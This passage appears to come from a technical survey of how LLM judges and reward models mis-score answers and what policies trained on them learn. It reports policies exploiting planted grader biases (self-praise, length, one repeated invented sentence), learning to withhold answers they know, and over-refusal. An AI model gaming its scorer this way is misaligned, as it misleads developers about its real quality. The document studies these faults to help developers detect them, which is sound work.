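The repair works because a judge that reaches its own answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its error rate. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit was 7%. When it saw the policy's answer, its false-positive rate was 71.9% even though the prompt told it to recompute, which suggests that the answer influenced its calculation.

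Writing an answer first may not explain all of the improvement. The repair also replaced the judge's own score with a stricter rule, a match between two answers. In a later experiment with a Gemma policy, the independent solver also had 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge.

Writing its own answer before judging others doesn't help a judge that can't solve the problem. Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs for programming problems, then measured how far the percentage of picks the judge accepted exceeded the percentage that were actually correct. Answering first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

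The method also needs a final answer that the judge can match against its own. On the chicken question, a judge that had written "74 °C" would reject "a suitable temperature". But a question about the causes of a war has many good answers, and few would match the judge's. Before reading the policy's answer, the judge could instead list the details that a good answer needs. Zhou suggests a similar approach, a rubric written in advance, but leaves it to future work.

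### A judge with the official answer

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) report much lower false-positive rates in *Beyond Case Law*. They collected questions about fire-safety rules that the public had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official replies. GPT-4o answered the questions and then, under a second prompt, judged whether each answer was factually correct and comprehensive enough compared with the official reply. Two of the researchers also rated the answers and agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88).

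| | Researchers: correct | Researchers: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

These figures are shares of all cases. The researchers rated 28% of the answers incorrect, so the judge's false-positive rate was 0.9 / 28, or about 3%. About 1.4% of the answers it accepted were bad. Only about 8% of its errors were false positives. The rest were false rejections, which affected 15% of the answers that the researchers considered correct.

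Having the official answer probably explains much of the difference from the debate study, though the requirement to be comprehensive may also have made the judge stricter. The studies also used different models and tasks, so they don't show how much a reference answer helps by itself. A reference answer doesn't guarantee that a judge will accept few bad answers. The judges that accepted empty answers also had a reference answer, and GPT-4o accepted about 15% of the empty answers, compared with 3% of the wrong legal answers.

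One example from the legal study shows how hard it is to judge missing detail. The question asked when a military building needs its first fire inspection if nobody knows when it was approved for use. The official reply was to ask the Ministry of National Defense for the date. GPT-4o advised checking the regulations or asking the fire authorities. The judge accepted this answer, but the researchers marked it incorrect. Chae and colleagues attribute such errors to generic answers that lack necessary specifics, but their comments on this example also call the advice functionally equivalent to the official reply.

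Their explanations of the wrongly rejected answers also conflict. They give one example of a factually consistent but underspecified answer, which the judge rejects and a person would accept. Elsewhere they say the judge mostly penalised answers with more detail than a short official reply, though both could be true of different answers. Either way, the judge was sometimes stricter than people about missing detail and sometimes more lenient.

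### What these rates leave out

None of these four studies gives a false-positive rate for vague or evasive answers. The legal study comes closest, but it doesn't report how many generic answers the judge evaluated. Accepting eight out of ten would show a serious weakness, whereas accepting eight out of two hundred would be a good result.

A low overall false-positive rate can hide such a blind spot. Suppose a scorer is given 1,000 bad answers, of which 970 are plainly wrong and 30 are vague. It accepts 5 of the wrong answers and 27 of the vague ones. Its false-positive rate is 3.2%, about the same as in the legal study, but it accepts 90% of the vague answers. If training then changes the policy so that half of its bad answers are vague, the overall rate rises to about 45%, even though the scorer hasn't changed. To detect the problem before training, a developer would need a sample with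 enough vague answers to calculate a separate rate for them.

PrincipleBench, a test that Wang and colleagues built from human labels, could help measure how often scorers accept vague answers. It has 487 pairs in which one answer meets a stated principle and the other doesn't, and all three annotators had to agree on the label. One of the faults it covers is missing key information, which is broader than vagueness. The test measures which of two answers a scorer prefers, so it doesn't give an acceptance rate. Developers could get one by having the scorer judge each answer separately.

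## What a trained model takes over from its scorer's errors

Users will ask a policy questions that were not in its training, so the harm from a scoring error depends on whether the policy repeats the error on those questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested this with 814 training runs. Errors that followed a recognisable kind of question, or a form of answer, spread to new questions, while errors about single answers mostly affected only the question where they occurred.

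### Teaching a policy to say "I don't know"

The runs trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Each run used reinforcement learning on 750 questions and tested the policy on about 750 others. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer earned 0 and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

The scorers included an answer key, five LLM judges that were about the same size as the policies and had no reference answer, and a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Yue and Vance also built artificial scorers whose errors they placed by hand.

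Each small judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct. With the acceptance threshold at 0.5, a Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies trained with it learned to answer nearly everything. To teach abstention, Yue and Vance raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only about 35% of answers. The Qwen judge's threshold had to be about 0.98, so it rejected many answers that it rated as very probably right.

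### When abstaining earns more than answering

Suppose the policy has a probability p of being right on some kind of question. The scorer accepts a share t of the right answers of that kind and a share f of the wrong ones. The average reward for answering is

p × t + (1 − p) × f

and the reward for abstaining is 0.5. With a perfect answer key, t is 1 and f is 0, so answering earns p. The policy then does best to answer when it is right more than half the time, which is what the developer wants.

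With a strict judge, f is close to zero. If the policy also knows the subject well, p is close to 1 and answering scores about t. Abstaining therefore scores higher whenever the judge accepts fewer than half of the right answers of that kind, however well the policy knows them. If the policy is right 90% of the time and f is 2%, abstaining scores higher unless the judge accepts more than about 55% of the right answers.

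The training algorithm acts on this difference one question at a time. Suppose the policy answers a question eight times. Seven answers are correct but rejected, and the other is "I don't know". The average reward is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so the abstention gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each correct answer gets about −0.4. The update makes the policy more likely to abstain on that question, and possibly on others like it.

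### The lost capitals

In the main case, the category was capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, which made up 17 of the 750 training questions. Llama answered 12 correctly, but the Qwen judge at its strict threshold rejected 11 of those. It gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, just below the threshold.

Yue and Vance then asked Llama for the capitals of 270 former states that were not in the training data. Before training, Llama had given the right capital for 187 of them. Afterwards it answered "I don't know" to 98% of those 187, though it still answered nearly all the questions about present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions on which it had abstained, so training had taught it to withhold answers it could still produce.

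Strictness alone explains some of this. Yue and Vance trained other Llama policies with an answer key that rejected right answers at random, and chose runs that abstained about as often overall as the policies trained with the four strict judges. The policies trained with the answer key lost about half of the former-state capitals, compared with 89–98% for those trained with the strict judges.

The loss would be easy to miss in the usual totals. Across all the new questions, policies trained with the strict judges abstained on 25.5% of the answers they knew, compared with 26.6% for policies trained with random rejections. The judges mainly changed which questions the policies abstained on.

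The same pattern appeared in a second category, questions that ask which country a place is in. On new questions of this kind, the Llama policies trained with the judges abstained on 83% of the answers Llama had been sure of, compared with 42% for those trained with random rejections and 3% for those trained with an answer key.

### Changing twelve verdicts

To find out whether the twelve training answers caused the loss, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts. They copied a judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. The table gives the share of known former-state capitals on which the policy later abstained.

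| Rejected, out of twelve | Llama, lenient list | Llama, strict list | Qwen, strict list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | not run | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | not run | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 90% | 97% | 76% |

The lenient list accepted about as many answers as the answer key did. The study's strongest evidence is the comparison between accepting and rejecting twelve answers out of 750, because it changes so few verdicts and the two sets of three runs don't overlap. Llama abstained on 0%, 1% and 13% of the capitals when the twelve were accepted, and on 79%, 93% and 100% when they were rejected. The average reward on ordinary test questions, marked by the answer key, fell by less than three points out of 100. A small random sample could also miss twelve answers in 750.

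The result with the strict list doesn't fit the expected-reward argument neatly. The scorer rejected only four of the twelve right answers, so answering should have earned more reward than abstaining, but Llama still abstained on 85% of the capitals. The strict list also rejected many answers to other questions, which may have made Llama more likely to abstain in general. Yue and Vance tested a simple expected-reward rule and found that it didn't explain the differences between judges. The argument explains why a policy would move towards abstaining, but it can't be used to predict how far.

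The policies also exaggerated their judges' tendencies. At the strict threshold, Llama abstained on 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

### Why a vote of five judges did not help

A majority vote usually cancels errors that judges make independently, but these judges tended to reject the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right answer on the dataset containing the capitals, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

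The vote of all five told right answers from wrong ones better than any single member did. But when Yue and Vance set it to accept 35% of answers, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve, and the policies lost 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals. A looser vote would have rejected only two of the twelve for Qwen and four for Llama, but Yue and Vance didn't train with it.

The policies lost none of the capitals when the scorer had access to more knowledge, either because Sonnet was the judge or because the Qwen judge read the reference answer at its normal threshold. Another scorer did well without a judge. It took 32 answers from the untrained policy and, if at least 20 agreed, used the common answer as the key. The resulting policies earned almost the same reward on new questions as those trained with the real key, and lost about one capital in ten. This works for short answers, where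 agreement is easy to check. Agreement would be a poor guide for open-ended questions, since a policy could repeatedly give the same vague answer.

### Rewarded wrong answers mostly stayed put

The opposite error, rewarding a wrong answer, carried over to new questions much less. On training questions, each judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, which shows that the policy had learned that judge's mistakes. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

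An artificial scorer accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern for a policy to detect. After training, 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions were ones the scorer accepted. On new questions the share was 35–36%, about what chance would give, because the policy had memorised the rewarded answers for individual training questions.

A lenient scorer still does harm in this setting, because the model trained on its scores doesn't learn to abstain. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per hundred new questions after training with the Qwen judge at its normal threshold, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

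In Zhou's mathematics experiment, a policy's wrong answers became more convincing, which shows that false positives can spread beyond single questions. Training against a panel of three judges did not remove the problem. Zhou's results are compatible with those of Yue and Vance if Zhou's policy learned a style of plausible error while theirs learned separate wrong facts. Yue and Vance also found more spread for wrong answers that every judge accepted, and attributed much of it to the form of the answer and the kind of question.

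The policies also learned little about new questions from correct verdicts. Even with the answer key or Sonnet as the scorer, training corrected only about one extra answer per hundred. The policies were about as good at choosing which questions to answer as the untrained model was when it wrote 32 answers to each question and abstained if those answers disagreed.

### The form of an answer spread

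To compare errors on one scale, Yue and Vance divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A result of 100% would mean that the error had as large an effect on new questions as on training questions.

| Error planted in, or made by, the scorer | Share that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepting an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Rejecting right answers to a random half of every kind of question | 4% |
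| Accepting wrong answers that one judge favours | 9% |
| Accepting wrong answers that every judge favours | 26% |
| Accepting long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejecting right answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

The scorer that favoured length accepted most wrong answers of five words or more. The policies trained with it gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A policy can do this on any question, because writing a longer answer doesn't require any knowledge of the question.

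In an extreme case, a smaller policy, a Granite model, was trained without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. In one of three runs, it answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, because its judge accepted that sentence.

A scorer's preference for one form of answer isn't always harmful. After training with an OLMo judge, Llama's answers on one dataset doubled in length. Of the questions it had previously got wrong and still answered, about a third were now marked correct. After training with the answer key as scorer instead, the figure was 12%. Some of the gain may reflect generous marking, but writing full sentences seems to have helped.

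### Whether vagueness would spread too

A policy can make almost any answer vague, just as it can make almost any answer long. It can write "it depends on several factors" in reply to most questions, so rewarding such answers on training questions could plausibly lead it to give them on new ones. Yue and Vance did not test this. Vagueness could spread less than length does, because whether an answer is vague depends on the question.

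Vagueness can also spread when vague answers earn more reward on average than specific ones. Suppose the policy is right with probability p, and the scorer accepts a fraction t of right answers and f of wrong ones. A specific answer then earns p × t + (1 − p) × f on average, and the policy does better to be vague whenever this is less than v, the average reward for a vague answer. If the policy is right 80% of the time, and the scorer accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a specific answer earns 0.58 on average, so vagueness is the better choice if the scorer accepts 60% of vague answers. The developer chooses the reward for "I don't know", but the reward for vagueness depends on the scorer's faults, and the developer may never have measured it.

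Work on open-ended text gives some support to the idea that forms spread. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a policy trained with a small LLM judge wrote excessively long replies, repeated details of the conversation and asked unnecessary clarifying questions. It also put several possible replies in brackets, which resembles answering several readings of a request. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, but the researchers didn't train with it. A reward based on length led to other faults.

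*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar gap between weak and strong judges. Policies trained with very small judges eventually earned very high scores from them, but their scores from a much larger judge fell sharply. The drop was smaller when the small judge reasoned before giving its verdict, but the larger judge's scores still fell as training continued. The study uses the larger judge as its standard, so any bias in that judge would affect the comparison.

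The capitals experiment has limits that matter for this inference. The policies were small, their answers were limited to 32 tokens, and both lost categories came from one dataset. Three even smaller models showed the same pattern more weakly. The clearest losses appeared only with a tightened threshold. At the normal threshold of 0.5, the judges' rejections had almost no effect on answers to new questions, and a developer who doesn't need to teach abstention may have no reason to tighten it.

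Yue and Vance made a preliminary attempt to study open-ended requests. Two judges scored answers to 1,200 harmless requests in ten categories, but the judges' rejections weren't concentrated in any category. Yue and Vance therefore couldn't use the task to test whether a blind spot would spread, and they didn't go on to train a model.

### Which planted biases a policy finds

A policy can learn to exploit a scorer's error only if it produces outputs that the error rewards during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a rubric grader and tracked when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy began to exploit them. The reward was a judge's normal rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected the feature that the planted bias favored. Because they recorded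 the two parts separately, they could see when the total rose without any improvement in the rubric score.

They planted four features, one per run, in each of two tasks. The features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing and praise for the answer itself. The policy exploited six of the eight combinations:

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio before exploitation | Step when exploitation began |
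|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Blessings | not reported | not exploited |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Fixed format | not reported | not exploited |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature tended to occur in good answers during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers and 32% of poor ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be (0.20 / 0.80) / (0.32 / 0.68), or 0.53. Within each task, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature was more common in good answers, probably because the ordinary reward for good answers then also reinforces the feature. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, though the order stayed the same when the researchers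 varied the size of the bonus.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy missed the other two biases because those features were rare in those tasks. Longer training might have uncovered them. Most features spread quickly once the policy discovered them. The fixed format on instructions spread more slowly, probably because it is harder to write. The policy produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly.

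Self-praise, the bias that took longest to appear, also did the most damage to performance on the trained task. The self-praising policy scored 36.1 on a health test, compared with 47.4 after clean training and 42.8 before training. But on a general test in which an LLM compares answers, the self-praising instruction model scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained one 8.5, so an LLM-judged test could hide the fault.

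Vague answers are easy to write, so a policy could probably start giving them routinely soon after it found that they scored well. It might exploit a bias towards them early if they often satisfy the rubric, but only after several hundred steps if the rubric demands detail, in which case a short pilot run would not reveal the problem.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) roughly estimates the risk by multiplying how often the policy writes a faulty answer by how often the judge accepts one. If 4% of answers have the fault and the judge accepts 10% of those, a step with 250 answers contains about one rewarded fault, which adds up to about 300 over 300 steps. In the same study, a policy exploited a deliberately flawed judge at roughly that number. If a policy wrote vague answers 10% of the time and the judge accepted 20% of them, each step would contain five rewarded vague answers. The threshold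 of about 300 came from other kinds of fault, so it is only a guide.

### Competing rewards against over-refusal

Rewarding only safety creates an incentive much like the one that led Llama to abstain. Refusing every request is safe, so a policy can score highly by refusing harmless ones too. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. They rewarded safe answers to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones, so a policy that refused a harmless prompt would lose the helpfulness reward.

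They also rewarded the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. On harmful prompts, the model earned more for exploring harmful possibilities in its reasoning, up to a limit, and earned a separate reward for ending with a safe answer. The idea was that a model that had worked through the dangerous reading of a request would be better at recognising a harmless one.

At first, training added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole response. The reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts that had no reward for harmful reasoning, and answers to those prompts became less helpful. Giving the reasoning and the answer separate rewards, and skipping responses whose answers offered nothing more to learn, kept the increase in harmful reasoning under control.

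The final model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance, compared with 0.910 for a model trained on a merged reward and 0.892 for one trained on a reward for the answer's safety alone. All three were also trained with the helpfulness reward on harmless prompts, so these scores don't show how much that reward contributed. Compliance here means that the model didn't refuse, so a vague reply to a harmless request could count as a success. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model became more informative or only refused less.

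### Removing bad labels before DPO

With DPO, a developer can try to remove mislabelled pairs before training. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of doing this on four datasets. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on the original and cleaned datasets, then scored its answers with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

The best method used six public reward models. If more than half preferred the rejected answer, it treated the pair as unreliable and either removed it or flipped its label. The table gives the average score after training:

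| Dataset | No cleaning | Pairs removed | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removal gave the best average score of any method on all four datasets. This is a little surprising if the flagged pairs were simply mislabelled. If 60 out of 100 flagged pairs have the wrong label, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones by 20. Removing the pairs eliminates that imbalance, but flipping their labels leaves 20 more right labels than wrong ones, which should be better still. If only 40 labels were wrong, both flipping and removal would do harm.

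The likely explanation is that many flagged pairs had some other fault. Yeh and Li read 50 of them from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, including bare greetings and vague questions. The answers to such prompts were usually generic or made up, so neither deserved to be labeled as chosen. Removing the pair solves this problem, whereas flipping its label still leaves a poor answer marked as chosen.

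Cleaning the data could also lower the average score. On HelpSteer2, removing the pairs that GPT-4o flagged as mislabelled reduced it from 6.51 to 5.66. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six reward models ranked in the opposite order to the label reduced it from 6.32 to 3.27. The benchmark has no verified labels, so it can't show how many of the removed pairs were mislabelled.

A vote of reward models has the same weakness as the vote of five judges. If most of the six prefer vague answers, they will flag a pair in which people correctly chose "74 °C at the thickest part" over "a suitable temperature". Removing that pair weakens the training signal for specific answers, and flipping its label trains the policy to be vague. If the reward model that evaluates the trained policy also prefers vague answers, the average score may still go up.

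## Reviewing scored answers by hand before training

Reward models and LLM judges often share blind spots, so checking one scorer with another can miss a fault that a person would notice. A developer can look for such faults before training by having two people read a few hundred scored answers:

1. Decide what result would stop or delay training.
2. Have the policy answer the training prompts, and run the scorer on its answers.
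3. Draw some answers at random and others from places where faults are likely or costly.
4. Have two reviewers label the answers separately, without seeing the scores.
5. Measure how well the reviewers agree, and settle their differences.
6. Reveal the scores, estimate the error rates, and read every answer on which the reviewers and the scorer disagree.

### Drawing the sample

The answers should come from the policy the developer is about to train, generated using the same prompts, sampling settings and length limit as the training run. A scorer may catch most of one model's mistakes but few of another's, so answers from a different model could give a misleading error rate.

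Suppose the policy answers 5,000 prompts once each, and the scorer accepts 3,000 answers and rejects 2,000. The reviewers read a random 200 of the accepted answers and a random 100 of the rejected ones. The developer needs the rejected answers to calculate the false-positive rate, the share of bad answers that the scorer accepts, because a decent scorer will have rejected most of the bad ones. They also show whether the scorer is discouraging good answers.

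The developer then adds 200 answers from particular places:

- the 50 with the highest scores, which best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning favour most
- 50 with scores close to the threshold, where a small change in the answer can change the verdict
- five from each of 20 kinds of question, such as medical, legal or historical ones

These extra answers help reviewers find faults, but they aren't typical of the whole set, so reviewers should leave them out of the overall error rates. At four minutes an answer, reading all 500 takes each reviewer about 33 hours.

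Before reading the scored answers, it helps to check that the scorer produced the recorded scores. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system in which one model rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to reference ratings. In an early version, the rewrite replaced the rubric with placeholder text. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder rubric. A developer who keeps the scorer's raw output can find such defaults with a simple search.

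### Labelling the answers

Reviewers shouldn't see the scores, because people tend to agree with a verdict they already know. In *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading law exams, Nagl reports that graders tend to give grades close to one they have already seen. The answers should also be in random order, so reviewers can't guess which ones scored well. For preference pairs, the developer hides which answer the scorer chose and shuffles the order within each pair.

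For each item, the reviewer first reads the question alone and writes down the details that a good answer needs. This makes it harder for a fluent answer to lower the reviewer's expectations. The reviewer then reads the answer and labels three things separately. For the question about the safe temperature for chicken, the sheet might look like this:

| Answer | Correct | Specific enough | Responsive |
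|---|---|---|---|
| "74 °C at the thickest part." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm not certain, but I think it's 74 °C." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "55 °C." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Chicken should reach a suitable temperature." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Always wash your hands and keep raw meat away from other food." | Yes | No | No |

An answer counts as bad if any label is "no". With only one label for overall quality, the last three answers would look the same, and the developer couldn't tell whether the scorer had a problem with facts or with vagueness.

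The review sheet should have a separate tick box for hedges, since they don't make an answer bad. Abstentions and refusals need a separate category, because whether they are acceptable depends on what the developer wants the policy to do. The sheet should also allow "can't tell" for correctness and "doesn't apply" for specificity, and leave space for comments.

### Borderline answers

Specificity is probably the hardest of the three labels to apply consistently. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) introduces CHARM-100, a test set of 100 chatbot conversations written by a language model, with reference labels for six qualities. A second round of annotation on half of the conversations matched the reference labels well on how natural the answer sounded (kappa 0.87) but less well on factual accuracy (0.62) and specificity (0.57).

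Up to 20 of the conversations are deliberately borderline. Some are polite refusals that appropriately steer the user towards safety but don't answer the question. Others give sound advice for the wrong country or climate, or are correct except for one subtle error. In some, it is debatable whether the question calls for concrete detail. Reviewers will meet similar cases, so they should practise together on about 20 of them and write down how they decided each one. Otherwise one reviewer may pass every polite refusal while the other fails them all.

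Rao and Callison-Burch also ran Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on the whole set. In the reference labels, 40 answers were very or somewhat vague. The judge labeled 15 of these vague, 20 specific, and five "not applicable". Excluding those five, it labeled 57% of the vague answers specific. This figure comes closer to a false-positive rate for vague answers than any result from the judge studies described earlier.

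The figure is still rough, because with 35 answers the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 72%, and the reference labels came from the same process that wrote the conversations. The judge also gave the rating "very specific" to all 21 of the moderately specific answers it assessed, so it seems to have overrated specificity in general. It did better on the very vague answers, rating only three of the 13 as specific.

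The five "not applicable" verdicts suggest that reviewers should decide whether the label applies before they read the answer. A judge that gives a vague answer this label is excusing it on the grounds that the question didn't need detail, and a person could easily do the same.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Suppose the two reviewers label all 300 random answers for specificity. Both call 180 specific enough, both call 60 too vague, and they disagree on 60. The first reviewer accepts 36 of those 60 and the second accepts 24. They agree on 80% of answers, but two people who often say "yes" will agree fairly often by chance. The first says "yes" to 72% of answers and the second to 68%, so the agreement expected by chance is

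0.72 × 0.68 + 0.28 × 0.32 = 0.58

Cohen's kappa measures how far they exceed this, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

That is slightly below the figure for specificity in CHARM-100. The reviewers should look for a pattern in the 60 disagreements, such as different views of "it depends", then clarify the instructions and label the answers again. They should settle the remaining differences, with a third person if necessary, before anyone reveals the scores, because seeing the scores might lead them to resolve close cases in the scorer's favour.

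Two reviewers are better than one, but their labels will still contain errors. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k graders, each with reliability r:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

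This gives 0.73 for two professors and 0.81 for three. Yes-or-no labels behave somewhat differently from averaged grades, but a second reviewer probably still adds more than a third would. Nagl reports that rubrics also raise agreement between human graders, especially rubrics written for a single task, which is another reason to list the necessary details for each question.

### Estimating the error rates

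After settling their differences, the reviewers have found 30 bad answers among the 200 accepted ones, or 15%. Another random 200 would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval shows which true rates are reasonably consistent with the sample. For an observed share p in a sample of n, its ends are

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here the interval runs from 10.7% to 20.6%. The simpler "plus or minus" formula gives similar numbers in this case, but works badly when faults are rare. If the reviewers had found no bad answers, it would give an interval from 0% to 0%.

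Among the 100 rejected answers, 10 are good and 90 are bad. To estimate the false-positive rate, the developer scales both samples up to the full set:

- 15% of the 3,000 accepted answers is 450 bad answers.
- 90% of the 2,000 rejected answers is 1,800 bad answers.
- The scorer therefore accepts about 450 of 2,250 bad answers, or 20%.

Allowing for chance in both samples, the interval is roughly 15% to 26%. Without scaling, the estimate would be 30 out of 120, or 25%. That is too high because the reviewers read one in 15 accepted answers but only one in 20 rejected answers.

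The separate labels allow the same calculation for each fault. In this invented breakdown, each bad answer has one main fault:

| Main fault | In 200 accepted | In 100 rejected | Scaled up, accepted | Scaled up, rejected | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 9 | 75 | 135 | 1,500 | 8% |
| Vague | 18 | 12 | 270 | 240 | 53% |
| Off the point | 3 | 3 | 45 | 60 | 43% |
| Any fault | 30 | 90 | 450 | 1,800 | 20% |

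The scorer catches most wrong answers but accepts about half of the vague ones. The interval for the vague-answer acceptance rate is wide, roughly 36% to 69%, but even 36% is far higher than the acceptance rate for wrong answers.

The reviewers then read all 40 disagreements with the scorer: 30 bad answers that it accepted and 10 good ones that it rejected. Some will turn out to be the reviewers' own mistakes, and others may come from the reference answer. In one system Wahi describes, the software that loaded human decisions had reversed some of them, and the model improving the instructions deleted correct rules to match the reversed decisions. If the reviewers change a label, they should record both versions, because they now know the score. They also need to recheck some answers on which they agreed with the scorer. Otherwise they will correct only the mistakes that made the scorer look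 less accurate.

### Rare faults

Even if a reviewer finds no examples of a fault in 100 random answers, the fault could still affect about 3% of all answers. Among 3,000 accepted answers, that would be 90 bad ones. If a fault affects a share p of answers, the chance that 100 random answers contain no examples is (1 − p)^100, which is 5% when p is about 3%. In general, when a sample has no faults, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by the number of answers read (the rule of three). Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 answers without a fault.

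Random samples are particularly poor at finding faults that affect one small group of questions. In the experiment by Yue and Vance, verdicts on 12 of the 750 training answers largely decided whether a policy would go on to withhold the capitals of former states. The chance that a random 50 of the 750 answers contains none of those 12 is

(700/750) × (699/749) × … × (689/739) ≈ 0.43

There is a further 38% chance that the sample contains exactly one, which a reviewer would probably dismiss as an isolated mistake. Only 19% of such samples contain two or more. The reviewers would need to read about 165 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

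Sampling by kind of question works much better here. The training set contained 17 questions about former capitals. If the reviewers read the answers to five of them, chosen at random, they have a 99% chance of seeing at least two of the 12. But this works only if the developer has made former capitals a separate category. If they are part of a large geography category, the five answers may all be about rivers. A language model could suggest narrower categories by grouping the questions by topic, though it might still miss the important one.

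Five answers are too few to estimate an error rate, so the developer should use them only to choose where to read more. A reasonable rule is to read 30 more answers from any category in which the scorer misjudged at least two of the five. If the scorer's true error rate is 10% in every category, each category has an 8% chance of triggering this rule, so a developer with 20 categories should expect one or two false alarms.

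### Whether the scorer picks the best answer to each prompt

A scorer can give reasonable scores overall and still choose poorly between answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with the dataset's reference scores.

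The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47, which many developers would accept. But much of this correlation came from prompts on which all four answers were good or all four were bad. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so it gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs it needed to separate.

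The most useful measure was how much of the possible gain the judge achieved:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

A judge that picks at random gets 0%, and one that always picks the best answer gets 100%. GPT-5 got 21%. In a smaller test on 500 prompts, five other judges all had lower correlations within prompts than overall:

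| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Easy comparisons can hide the problem. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each of the 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67%, although it was no better at separating the original four answers. In a pilot where one model wrote all the answers, as a policy does in training, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was 2%. The pilot had 24 prompts, so the 2% figure is very uncertain.

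When the judge compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one, recovery rose from 21% to 61%. This advantage disappeared in a stricter test that compared all four answers in pairs on a fixed budget. Landesberg didn't train any models, and the reference scores are only a stand-in for quality. Still, group-relative training and DPO also rely on comparing answers to the same prompt.

As part of the review, a developer can have the policy write four answers to each of 50 prompts and have reviewers label all 200. Suppose 55% of the answers are good, 90% of the prompts have at least one good answer, and the scorer's top choice is good on 62% of prompts. Recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the scorer achieves, is then (62 − 55) / (90 − 55), or 20%. Fifty prompts give only a rough estimate, but it would be enough to distinguish this scorer from one that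 nearly always finds a good answer when there is one.

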